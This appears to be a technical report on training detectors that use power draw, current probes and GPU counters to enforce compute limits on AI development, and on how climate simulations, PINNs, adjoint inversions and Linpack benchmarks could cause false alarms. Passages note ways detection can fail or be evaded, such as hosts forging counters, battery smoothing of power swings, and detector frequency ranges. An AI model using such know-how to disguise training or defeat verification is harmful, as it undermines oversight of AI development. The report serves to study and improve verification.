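# Scientific computing as a source of false alarms in AI training detection

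## Training detectors and scientific computing: the background

A training detector is a procedure that uses physical or hardware measurements to decide whether a set of chips is training a neural network. Researchers have proposed using such detectors to enforce limits on the development of large AI models. The chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Supercomputing centres run climate models, molecular simulations and engineering codes on the same accelerators, and someone who has only a power reading may mistake some of this work for training. A false alarm occurs when a detector flags a job as training that is not. It could lead to an inspection or a halted project for the scientists involved, so the false alarm rate matters to anyone who wants to put a detector into a rule.

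### Why measure from outside

A rule on large training runs is worth little unless someone can check who obeys it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a Prover, who develops AI systems and wants to show that they comply, and a Verifier, who wants to check. The Prover can be a company under its own government's laws or a party to a treaty, and Shavit assumes it would break the rule if it could still look compliant. A large run occupies hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. This makes the building hard to hide, but the Verifier still does not know what the chips inside are doing. Shavit proposed firmware that occasionally saves a snapshot of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which inspectors later compare with the developer's records. Many chips already sold lack the security features this needs. Power readings and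 hardware counters require less of the chip and do not involve reading the weights.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent proposal for a treaty with two compute thresholds. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s (a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU) outside monitored facilities. Five nodes of a current supercomputer, with four accelerators each, would exceed that limit, so most academic computing centres of any size would have monitors on site. Monitoring would begin by distinguishing training from inference (the use of an existing model), but scientific simulation is neither.

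### One step of training

A neural network is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. Training adjusts the weights in the matrices until the output is good. It does this in very similar steps, and a run may have hundreds of thousands of them.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of examples through the network and compute how wrong the output is. In the backward pass, they work through the layers in reverse and compute the gradient, which describes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight changed a little. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this is a physical constraint on anyone who tries to disguise a training run. Accelerators do most of this work on tensor cores, units that multiply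 small matrices at high speed, mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit number formats. Power draw is near its highest during this work.

Each chip computes a gradient from different examples, and the chips must add these gradients together before they can continue. An operation that involves a whole group of processors is called a collective. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to arrange this exchange. In the simplest, it happens once per step and overlaps with the backward pass, because the chips can send the gradients they have finished while they compute the rest. Models too large for one chip's memory need more traffic, because the chips store the weights in pieces and gather them again for both the forward and backward passes. The exchange produces regular bursts of network traffic, and power use dips to the extent that chips wait for data.

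The optimizer update comes last and changes every weight according to its gradient. It involves little arithmetic but many memory reads and writes, so memory speed limits it and the arithmetic units do little. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current of a single GPU and found a brief, deep dip at this point. They consider it the most recognisable mark of training. Inference has no backward pass or optimizer update. A training job also occasionally writes a checkpoint, a copy of its weights and optimizer state from which it can restart after a fault, and this can cause another pause.

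These swings in power draw are small on one chip. In a large run, every chip waits for the slowest, and thousands of accelerators then swing together instead of averaging each other out, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. Electrical engineers worry about these combined swings for reasons unrelated to AI policy. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) give the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) treats the same swings as a threat to grid stability.

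The depth and frequency of the dips are less settled than the general picture. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models the high-power phase as 55 to 80% of each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adopt that model with a drop of about 30% during synchronisation, whereas Jensen and colleagues give a figure of 80%. Engineers try to write software that runs communication and computation at the same time, because waiting chips cost money, and the better they succeed, the shallower the dips are likely to be.

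The usual figure for the training rhythm is about one step per second, and Kimpson and colleagues draw theirs from a range of 0.5 to 1.5 per second. Jensen and colleagues describe power dips every few seconds, and the largest dips in the power trace they used to test their equipment were 22 seconds apart. Steps can also be slow for the biggest models. Fan and colleagues trained a model with two trillion weights, of which 130 billion are active for any given token (a word or piece of a word), on 12,288 GPUs. Each GPU handled 8,192 tokens per step and sustained about 1.06 × 10^15 operations per second. A common estimate is six operations per active weight and token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward. Each GPU therefore performs about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per step, which takes about six seconds. One step every six seconds is below the range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second that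 Kimpson and colleagues' detector searches. They note that a verifier can extend the range downward by analysing longer stretches of data. But a wider range also includes more of the rhythms that other programs produce.

### Where a detector can look

Telemetry means measurements of a running chip or cluster that do not reveal the data it is processing. A verifier can collect it at four places, which differ in how detailed the measurements are and how much trust each place requires.

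The chip's own counters are the easiest to read. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. The verifier has to trust whoever controls that host. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even an H100 has no tamper-evident log. This is a minor problem for a cloud company watching its tenants but a serious one for an inspector who suspects the machine's owner, so Rahman and Tajdari assume extra hardware protection in the inspector's case.

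A current probe on one board avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of an H200, a later NVIDIA GPU, and took ten million samples a second. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same kind of coil at about 200,000 samples a second and states that the operator may run any software but cannot touch the probe. The verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the operator's readings, but does need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuing presence on site. The coil also detects only changes in current, not its steady level.

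Further from the chips, a power meter on the facility's supply measures the total load behind it. Kimpson and colleagues find in simulated data that a modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. The verifier does not have to trust the operator's chips or staff, but has to assume that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths the load. That assumption can be wrong even when the operator has no intent to deceive. Jensen and colleagues' EasyRider system uses filters and batteries to spread an 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds, and a data centre might install it purely to satisfy the grid operator.

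Finally, network taps record how much data the chips exchange, when they exchange it, and which chips are involved. Kimpson and colleagues group them with the channels that require a verifier to trust hardware the operator controls.

None of these instruments measures what a computation is for. A facility meter responds to a periodic schedule, and Kimpson and colleagues conclude that if two programs produce statistically identical traces, any detector that works from the traces will flag them equally often. Whether scientific programs produce traces similar enough to those of training to cause false alarms depends on how the programs run.

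### How a simulation runs

A simulation computes the behaviour of a physical system step by step from equations, without learned parameters. The programmer divides space into a grid of cells, or represents matter as a set of particles, and gives each chip a share. In each time step, the chips compute new values for each cell from its old values and those of its neighbours, then exchange values along the borders between their shares. In molecular dynamics, the particles are atoms, the equations give the forces between them, and each step covers one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). The program writes output at intervals.

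The climate model ICON shows this on a large scale. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, ran it with a grid spacing of 1.25 km, which takes 336 million atmospheric cells on each of 90 levels. The time step was 10 seconds for the atmosphere and 60 for the ocean. For the atmosphere, pairs of processors exchange border data by messages. The ocean model includes an equation that couples the whole surface, and solving it requires communication among all the processors involved. At the end, the program saves its entire state, some 16,000 gibibytes, so that a later job can resume from there, much as a training job writes a checkpoint. The program does only a little arithmetic on each value it reads from memory, so memory bandwidth limits its speed and the GPU does not use its full power allowance.

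How fast such a program steps depends on the size of the machine. On 20,480 chips of the German supercomputer JUPITER, the model simulated 145.7 days per day, or nearly 15 atmospheric steps a second, which is well above the pace of training. On 2,048 chips it simulated 32.7 days per day, or about three steps a second. The ocean has a longer step, so it averages one step every 1.8 seconds in that smaller run and about three every two seconds on 8,192 chips of the Swiss machine Alps. Both ocean rates lie inside the range that Kimpson and colleagues search when looking for training. These calculations cover only timing. The ocean part runs on the conventional processors beside the GPUs, and whether its cycle changes the total power enough to be detected would have to be measured.

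Climate simulations and AI training can run on the same chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open language model, on a partition of 10,752 GH200 chips. The climate model ICON used 8,192 chips from the same partition. According to *Apertus* (2025), the larger version of the language model needs about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Climate runs are shorter, but they are also steady and can last for days. The 13 simulated months that Klocke and colleagues plan would take just under three days at their best speed. Full memory doesn't point to AI either, since the state of their model fills 8 tebibytes, more than the weights of the largest trillion-parameter models announced at the time. ICON's land component and the training software of Fan and colleagues both record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it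 at each step, which avoids the overhead of launching them one by one.

Simulation also differs from training in its number formats and traffic. It has traditionally used 64-bit numbers (FP64), while AI uses shorter ones, and it sends much of its traffic between neighbours, while training relies on collectives. Climate models are light on arithmetic, but scientific programs built on dense linear algebra can keep an accelerator's arithmetic units as busy as training does. Some scientists also train neural networks, for instance on weather records, and a detector that flags such a job is correct. If the rule was not meant to cover weather models, the job is an unintended catch, which is a problem with the rule rather than a measurement error.

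### Four outcomes and three rates

A yes/no test can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Suppose that a centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and that a detector produces the following (invented) results:

| | Training | Not training | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
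| All jobs | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of training jobs that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training jobs that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that are training, 90 of 135, or two thirds. Accuracy is the share of all jobs that the detector classifies correctly, 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

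Most detectors compute a score for each workload and flag those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off therefore raises both recall (the share of training that is caught) and the false-positive rate (the share of other work that is flagged). Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training runs to set a low cut-off and a cloud company with paying customers to set a high one.

Precision depends in addition on the base rate, the share of all jobs that is training. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

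precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

At a centre where 100 of 10,000 jobs are training, the same detector still flags 90 of them, but it also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Its precision falls from 67% to 15%, although the detector is no worse. Rahman and Tajdari's test collection is mostly training (867 of 1,404 runs), so precision measured on it cannot be applied to a supercomputer that mostly runs simulations. The false-positive rate carries over more easily, provided the non-training jobs are of the same kind. A rate averaged over idle chips, video rendering and simulations can hide a much higher rate for the simulations alone.

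A false-positive rate also can't be interpreted without knowing what the detector counts, which may be a stretch of time, a job or a whole project. At a rate of 1% per five-minute window, an innocent job that runs for a day would collect about three flags on average, because a day has 288 such windows. Kimpson and colleagues score windows of this length, then use a separate test to combine the scores into one decision about the run, with a target of one false alarm per thousand runs.

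## Deciding which scientific jobs count as false alarms

A false-positive rate also depends on which jobs the tester counted as training. The label is obvious for a language model and for a conventional climate run, but many scientific jobs lie between the two. Some train a network so small that no rule would cover it. Some use a finished network at every step of a simulation without changing it, and others compute gradients for days with no network at all. Two testers who run the same detector on the same jobs can publish different error rates if they label these cases differently.

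### Two questions for each job

Most jobs can be classified by asking first whether the job adjusts a neural network's weights by gradient descent or a related gradient-based method and, if so, whether the run is of the size and kind the rule was meant to restrict.

| Adjusts network weights? | Size and kind the rule means? | Examples | A flag is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training a large language model | A correct detection |
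| Yes | No | Fitting a small network to one equation; perhaps a large weather model | An unintended catch |
| No | Does not arise | Climate simulation; protein-structure prediction; weather data assimilation | A false alarm |

The answers have to come from the program and its settings, because answers inferred from telemetry would rely on the same evidence as the detector and could not independently check it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, avoided this problem by running known networks on a university cluster and labelling the jobs by hand. All 3,430 labelled jobs are neural-network training. Of these, 72 are runs of SchNet and DimeNet, two networks for molecules, and belong in the second row of the table. The dataset has no simulations, so nobody can use it to calculate a false-positive rate for them.

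The machine a job runs on does not determine whether it counts as a false alarm either. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes training language models on Aurora, a supercomputer built for science. One model had a billion weights and was trained on four trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, enough to require approval under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

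The tester must also decide whether each label applies to a short sample, a job or a whole training run. Tang and colleagues gave every GPU in a job the job's label and then cut one-minute samples from the recordings. One of their classifiers, built to identify which network a job was training, was right for 93% of samples from the middle of a job but only 82% from the first minute. They suspect that many jobs were still loading data at that point, in which case those samples were labelled as training but contained none. Labelling by job can also cause errors when the label depends on the size of the whole run. Many centres limit how long a job may last, so a long run is split into a chain of jobs that each resume from a checkpoint. A tester who applied a compute threshold to each job separately might find every one too small.

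### Physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is a network that scientists train to be the solution of an equation. Lyu and Jabeen (2026), in *Fewer Parameters, Longer Runtimes*, use the temperature T of seawater as an example. The network takes a depth z and a time t and returns a temperature, which should obey the diffusion equation ∂T/∂t = k ∂²T/∂z². If there are also N measurements T_i, training minimises

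L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (T_θ(z_i, t_i) − T_i)² + (w/M) Σ r_θ(z_j, t_j)²,

where r_θ = ∂T_θ/∂t − k ∂²T_θ/∂z².

Here θ denotes the network's weights. The first term is the data misfit, the average squared difference between the network's output and the measurements. The second contains the residual r, which is how far the output is from satisfying the equation, at M points that need no measurements. The number w sets the balance between the two terms. Similar terms enforce the initial and boundary conditions. If the constant k is unknown, the optimizer can fit it along with the weights, as *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* (2025) explains.

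The residual makes a PINN's training step unusual. Ordinary training needs only the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, but a PINN also needs the derivatives of its output with respect to depth and time to compute the loss. The software works backward through the network for the first derivatives, then backward through that calculation for the second derivative, and finally back through everything for the gradient of the weights. Lyu and Jabeen timed this for a network of 4,353 weights on a conventional processor. A forward pass took 0.53 milliseconds and the whole calculation took 4.06 milliseconds, or 7.65 forward passes. The usual rule of thumb for training is about three.

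Equations with higher derivatives need much more time and memory. In a test in *Computing high-order mixed derivatives in physics-informed neural networks using multi-index Bell polynomials* (2026), each further order multiplied the time by 3.9 in PyTorch and 4.3 in JAX, two common machine-learning libraries, and both ran out of memory beyond the fourth order. A detector tuned to the proportions of a language model's training step could miss such a job, which would be a false negative because the job is still training.

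PINNs are usually small because each one represents the solution to a single problem, with a handful of inputs and outputs. In *Validation of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in a One-Dimensional Magnetohydrodynamic Inverse Problem*, Sandnes, Chen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the flow of a magnetised fluid from measurements at one edge. They tried networks of many sizes and found that accuracy improved sharply at around 10,000 weights. They chose seven layers of 80 units (39,282 weights) because larger networks took longer and were only slightly more accurate. Each network trained in 0.6 to 1.3 hours on one H200. The training used FP64 arithmetic, so anyone who assumes that FP64 means simulation would mislabel the job.

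*PT-PINNs* (2025) describes a larger network for turbulent flow, with seven layers of 512 units, or about 1.6 million weights. It took 39 hours to train on one consumer graphics card. The network in *PEST* (2026) is larger still, with about 170 million weights, and also trained on a single GPU. It combines physics with the transformer design that language models use.

Language models are much larger and take far more computation to train. Trinity Large, which Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, has 400 billion weights, ten million times as many as the network for the magnetised fluid. It uses 13 billion of them for each token and trained on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The longest run by Sandnes and colleagues comes to about 5 × 10^15, with a generous allowance of ten forward passes per point and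 iteration. That is two million times below the lower threshold of Scher and colleagues' treaty, while Trinity Large is above the upper one. The gap in GPU time is similar. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, another language model. A typical PINN therefore counts as training under the first question but falls far outside the rule under the second.

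### Trained networks inside simulations

Molecular dynamics simulations require the forces between atoms at every time step. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so chemists run them for a sample of atomic arrangements and train a network, called a neural force field, to reproduce the results. The simulation then uses this network, with its weights fixed, to compute the forces at each of millions of steps. Fitting the network is training, usually on a small scale, but running the simulation is inference, so a flag on the simulation is a false alarm.

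A simulation that uses a neural force field would be easier to mistake for training than most scientific jobs. Many of these networks predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, then calculate the forces by differentiating that energy with respect to the atoms' positions. The simulation therefore runs a backward pass through the network at every time step, but no optimizer updates the weights. A detector that treats a backward pass as proof of training would work for a chatbot but would misclassify this simulation. Some projects also alternate between simulation and training. They simulate until they reach an arrangement unlike those in the training data, compute the correct forces for it and train the network again, so each phase needs its own label.

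Protein-structure prediction is easier to classify. A network such as AlphaFold or its open counterpart OpenFold takes a protein's sequence and predicts the positions of its atoms. Biologists may run it on thousands of sequences, but this is inference however much computing it takes, because the weights don't change. The runs that originally set OpenFold's weights count as AI training.

Published labels often leave out this distinction. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts GPU programs by their power use and puts DeePMD, a neural force field, and OpenFold under the heading "HPC + ML" (high-performance computing plus machine learning). The heading shows that a network is present but not whether its weights were changing. The paper describes OpenFold as an inference pipeline, yet the input it lists is OpenProteinSet, a collection published as training data. For DeePMD it lists batch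 sizes, which suggests training more than a molecular dynamics simulation. Both programs fell into the same power class as the training of LLaMA2, a language model. This resemblance is a warning about false alarms if the two jobs were inference, but it is what a detector should find if they were training.

A climate model can also contain a neural network. Many clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so most models estimate their effects with approximate formulas. Researchers can instead train a network on the output of a finer simulation and use it in place of the formulas. Once the network is trained, a climate run that uses it is a simulation with some inference, so its label is negative.

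The label changes if researchers train the network through the simulation, so that the gradient passes back through the equations as well as the layers. *Physics-informed Reduced Order Modeling of Time-dependent PDEs via Differentiable Solvers* (2025) reports jobs of this type, the longest taking 38 hours on four A100 GPUs. These jobs step through physical equations as any simulation does, but they count as training because they also update weights.

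### Adjoint methods: the structure of training without a network

Two older techniques come closer to training than any ordinary simulation does. A weather forecast has to start from the present state of the atmosphere, which instruments measure only in places. Four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var) looks for the starting state whose forecast best fits the observations over a period of time. *Learning 4DVAR inversion directly from observations* (2022) gives the quantity to minimise as

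J(X₀) = ½ Σ_t ‖H_t(M_t(X₀)) − Y_t‖².

X₀ is the unknown starting state, and M_t is the forecast model, run from the start to time t. H_t converts the model's state into what the instruments would have measured, and Y_t is what they actually measured. The double bars stand for a squared difference that gives accurate instruments more weight. To find how J changes with X₀, the computer passes the misfits backward through the time steps of the forecast. This adjoint method is equivalent to the backpropagation that trains neural networks.

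Seismic full-waveform inversion works the same way underground. A survey crew sets off a sound source, called a shot, and records the waves that return. The program sends a simulated wave through a trial map of wave speeds and compares the result with the recording. It then propagates the difference backward in time to correct the map.

| Part of the step | Training a network | 4D-Var | Full-waveform inversion |
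|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Run a batch through the layers | Run the forecast from a trial starting state | Send a wave through a trial map |
| Compare | Compute the loss | Compute the misfit to observations | Compute the misfit to recorded waves |
| Backward | Go back through the layers | Go back through the time steps | Go back through the time steps |
| Update | Network weights | Starting state of the atmosphere | Wave speeds in the ground |
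| Repeat with | The next batch | The same observations | The same shots or the next few |

Richardson (2018), in *Seismic Full-Waveform Inversion Using Deep Learning Tools and Techniques*, wrote the inversion as a recurrent neural network, which applies the same operations repeatedly, with each repetition as one time step of the wave. He ran it in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and proved that the gradient TensorFlow computes automatically is the same as the one from the adjoint method. He also used Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, on two shots at a time. Because the total gradient is a sum over shots, chips that handle different shots have to add their results before the update, just as they do in training. Similarly, *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (2024) describes weather data assimilation in JAX without a hand-written adjoint. The software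 libraries a job loads are therefore not enough to classify it.

A detector might use some differences between inversion and training. The forward run can have thousands of time steps, far more than a typical network has layers, and all of them lead to a single update. Updates may therefore come much more slowly than in training. There are also fewer of them: Richardson needed about 200 on his small test problem, while a large training run may have hundreds of thousands. The backward run also needs the wave's earlier states, which don't fit in memory in realistic surveys, so seismic programs compress them, write them to disk or compute them again. Measurements are still needed to show whether these differences are visible in a power trace. Until then, inversion jobs are the hardest fair test of a detector that looks for a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

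Both techniques are negatives under the first question, because the numbers they update are physical quantities. A rule that defined training as any fitting of parameters by gradients would include them, presumably by accident. Limiting the rule to neural networks would not quite fix this, since Richardson's inversion is formally a network whose trainable variables are wave speeds. A safer test is what the updated numbers represent. A wave speed describes a place in the ground, so it has a meaning outside the program that a network weight lacks.

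This test also settles two mixed cases. In *Deep Neural Helmholtz Operators for 3D Elastic Wave Propagation and Inversion* (2023), a trained network replaces the wave simulation, and the inversion sends gradients back through it. The inversion changes only the wave speeds and leaves the network's weights frozen, so it is not training. *Automatic Differentiation-based Full Waveform Inversion with Flexible Workflows* (2024) offers an option in which a network generates the map of the ground. With that option on, the program updates the network's weights, so the job is training.

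### What the labels do to the error rate

In this invented example, a tester has 100 jobs: 10 large training runs, 20 small scientific training runs such as PINNs and force-field fits, and 70 simulations, inversions and inference jobs. The detector flags 9 of the large runs, 12 of the small ones and 7 of the other 70 jobs. The detector's output is the same in every row below, and only the label of the 20 small runs changes.

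| Small training runs labelled | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7 of 70 (10%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
| Negative | 19 of 90 (21%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| Left out | 7 of 70 (10%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

Labelling the small training runs as negative doubles the false-positive rate, although 12 of the 19 jobs then counted as false positives really were training. Excluding the small runs gives the best available figures for both the false-positive rate and recall, but a real computing centre cannot exclude them.

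The negative label can also make a detector look better. If this one had flagged only 1 of the 20 small runs, the negative label would give a rate of 8 in 90, or 9%, which is lower than the 10% for jobs that are not training, because the small runs would add easy cases to the total. A tester can avoid this problem by publishing the three counts separately, as 9 of 10, 12 of 20 and 7 of 70. The last is the strict false-positive rate, and the middle one measures unintended catches. Readers who classify the small runs differently can then recombine the counts.

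## Dense linear-algebra benchmarks and emulated double precision

High-Performance Linpack (HPL) is the benchmark behind the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It contains no neural network, so any detector that flags it as AI training has raised a false alarm. Like training, though, it spends nearly all its time multiplying large matrices. Few people run HPL on a whole machine, but many materials-science codes also rely on matrix multiplication, and new software lets them run it on hardware that chipmakers built for AI.

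### How HPL works

HPL solves a system of N linear equations in N unknowns, Ax = b, where the matrix A is dense, meaning that almost none of its entries are zero. It uses the elimination taught in school, subtracting multiples of one equation from the others until one equation has only one unknown, then working backward to find the rest. Keeping the multiples and the reduced equations gives two triangular matrices, L and U, whose product is A with its rows reordered, so the method is called LU factorisation. HPL does this in FP64 and takes about (2/3)N³ operations. A machine's score is that operation count divided by the running time.

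HPL eliminates a whole panel of columns at a time to keep the processors busy. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on the Aurora supercomputer. The CPUs factorise the panel and broadcast it to the other CPUs that need it. They also swap rows, to avoid dividing by very small numbers, and solve a small triangular system. The GPUs then multiply two thin matrices and subtract the product from the rest of A. This step, the trailing update, accounts for nearly all the arithmetic. The program then repeats the process on a matrix one panel smaller.

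Aurora's best run used 9,234 nodes with six GPUs each, on a matrix with 28.8 million rows and panels of 384 columns. That works out to about 75,000 steps and 1.6 × 10^22 operations, which must have taken about 4.4 hours at the reported speed.

### The mixed-precision version

HPL-MxP solves the same kind of problem but does most of the arithmetic in short number formats. This alone would give an inaccurate answer, so the program then improves it by iterative refinement. It computes in FP64 how far the answer is from satisfying the equations, uses the low-precision L and U to estimate a correction, adds the correction and repeats.

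The equation 3x = 1 shows why this works. Suppose the low-precision arithmetic is good to two digits and gives 0.33 for one third. The first answer is x = 0.33, which leaves an error of 1 − 3 × 0.33 = 0.01. Multiplying that error by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, so x becomes 0.3333. The next round gives 0.333333. Each round adds two correct digits, even though the value used for one third stays at 0.33. Only the error has to be computed accurately, and for a matrix this takes far less work than the factorisation. *HPL-MxP benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2026) specifies a more robust way of choosing the corrections, called GMRES, but it divides the work between low and high precision in the same way.

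On Aurora, the GPUs factorise the matrix in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, and the conventional processors do the refinement. BF16 takes a quarter of the memory of FP64, so the matrix could have twice as many rows, 57.7 million. The factorisation takes about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, eight times as many as for HPL, but the run would still have been shorter than HPL's, at about 3.1 hours.

### Record scores

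The Chinese machine LineShine leads the TOP500 of November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops (10^18 operations per second), according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The American machines El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora follow, and Germany's JUPITER is fifth. The HPL scores and power figures in the table come from the June TOP500 list (2026), which has the same five machines in the same order. LineShine also entered the HPL-MxP ranking in June, in fourth place. El Capitan led that ranking in November 2025, according to its manufacturer, HPE (2025). Its mixed-precision score comes from HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*, and those of Aurora and Frontier come from Goto and colleagues.

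| Machine | HPL, exaflops | HPL-MxP, exaflops | Ratio | Power listed with HPL, megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 42.2 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 24.6 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.64 | 11.5 | 38.7 |

LineShine gains least from the short formats because it has no GPUs. The other three have accelerators with tensor cores or similar units, and their scores rise by a factor of eight or more.

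### How the runs resemble training

A power meter would register both benchmarks as heavy, sustained loads. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, puts that machine's draw during HPL at 30 megawatts, against a peak of 34.8. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPU power was similar for both benchmarks on nodes of Frontier, but HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version, used 79% less energy because it finished sooner.

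Processes across the whole machine also run in lockstep, as they do in a large training run. Goto and colleagues report that a delay in one process can hold up an entire column of processes, and they rewrote one communication step after such stalls.

These benchmarks can also repeat their steps at about the same rate as AI training. In Aurora's HPL-MxP run, the first trailing update takes about 10^19 operations. At the run's average speed, that takes 0.9 seconds, or slightly more than one step per second, which is the usual rate for training. HPL in FP64 begins at about 1.6 steps per second. Both rates are within the 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second that Kimpson and colleagues' power detector searches. As with the ocean model, these calculations cover only timing. Both benchmarks prepare the next panel while the GPUs are still updating the matrix, so the power may dip very little between steps.

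### How they differ from training

The clearest difference is that the matrix shrinks during the run. When half its rows and columns remain, the trailing update covers a quarter of the original area and takes about a quarter of the time. By then the program has done seven eighths of its arithmetic. If Aurora kept its average speed throughout, the HPL-MxP steps would speed up by less than 2% in the first five minutes but by about 30% in the first hour. After roughly 1.4 hours they would exceed 1.7 per second and leave the detector's range. HPL would leave it within half an hour.

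A training run normally has the same step time on its tenth day as on its first. A detector that scores five-minute windows one at a time could miss drift in step time, but a verifier who compares windows an hour apart should find it easily. This check would take little work to add to any detector that relies on rhythm.

Power and speed also fall towards the end of a run. Goto and colleagues measured each phase of Aurora's HPL run and found that matrix multiplication dominates early on, while row swaps dominate near the end, when the remaining matrix is too small to keep the GPUs busy. Their HPL-MxP run had a short warm-up, a long plateau and then a gradual decline. *The L-CSC cluster* (2018) describes a machine whose operators slowed the fans towards the end of a Linpack run because the load had dropped so much.

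HPL's traffic also differs from that of the simplest form of training, in which every chip takes part in one sum. HPL arranges its processes in a grid, 162 by 342 on Aurora, then sends panels along the grid's rows and exchanges matrix rows along its columns. But training runs for the largest models also divide their chips into groups, so a grid pattern alone does not rule out training.

Benchmark runs are much shorter than large training runs, which take weeks. El Capitan's first record run took 1.75 hours, by Lockwood's account. But operators tune the machine before a record run. ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights* describes how they test groups of nodes to find slow ones and then search for the best settings, which can occupy a machine for a week or more. A verifier would see a long series of short, intense jobs, and a training run that resumes from checkpoints can look similar. The change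 in step time distinguishes the two better than job length does, because a resumed training job continues at its old pace, whereas the steps in each benchmark job start slow and get faster.

These benchmark runs are rare. Aurora has made no full-system submission since November 2024, and only 27 systems were new to the latest TOP500. An operator could announce the runs in advance. They are more useful as test cases, since a detector that can't tell HPL-MxP from training will probably also fail on lesser-known programs that spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

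### A published rule, applied to the benchmarks

The Kempner Institute, an AI research centre at Harvard, publishes a monitoring tool that sorts each GPU's activity into twelve categories. The rules appear in the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*. They use hardware counters from NVIDIA's monitoring software, and the tool goes through them in order and stops at the first match. Row 1 is for idle GPUs. The next three rows matter here ("SM active" is the share of time that the GPU's main processing blocks have work):

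| Row | Condition | Category | Explanation in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tensor cores at least 50% active, SM at least 60% | Tensor-heavy compute | Deep-learning training or large-scale inference |
| 3 | Tensor cores at least 15%, SM at least 40% | Tensor compute | Mixed precision, moderate load |
| 4 | FP64 at least 20%, SM at least 50% | FP64 / HPC compute | Scientific double-precision work |

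The tool is meant to help users see whether they are wasting their GPUs. The Institute does not offer it as a training detector, and row 2 does not separate training from inference. But the rows rest on the obvious first idea for a detector based on counters, which is that tensor-core activity indicates AI and FP64 activity indicates science. The thresholds are also precise enough to work out what they imply.

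HPL-MxP, which solves linear equations, falls in row 2, so the rule would classify it as deep learning. Its factorisation keeps the tensor cores busy, and if CPUs do the refinement, as on Aurora, the GPU's FP64 counter stays near zero throughout.

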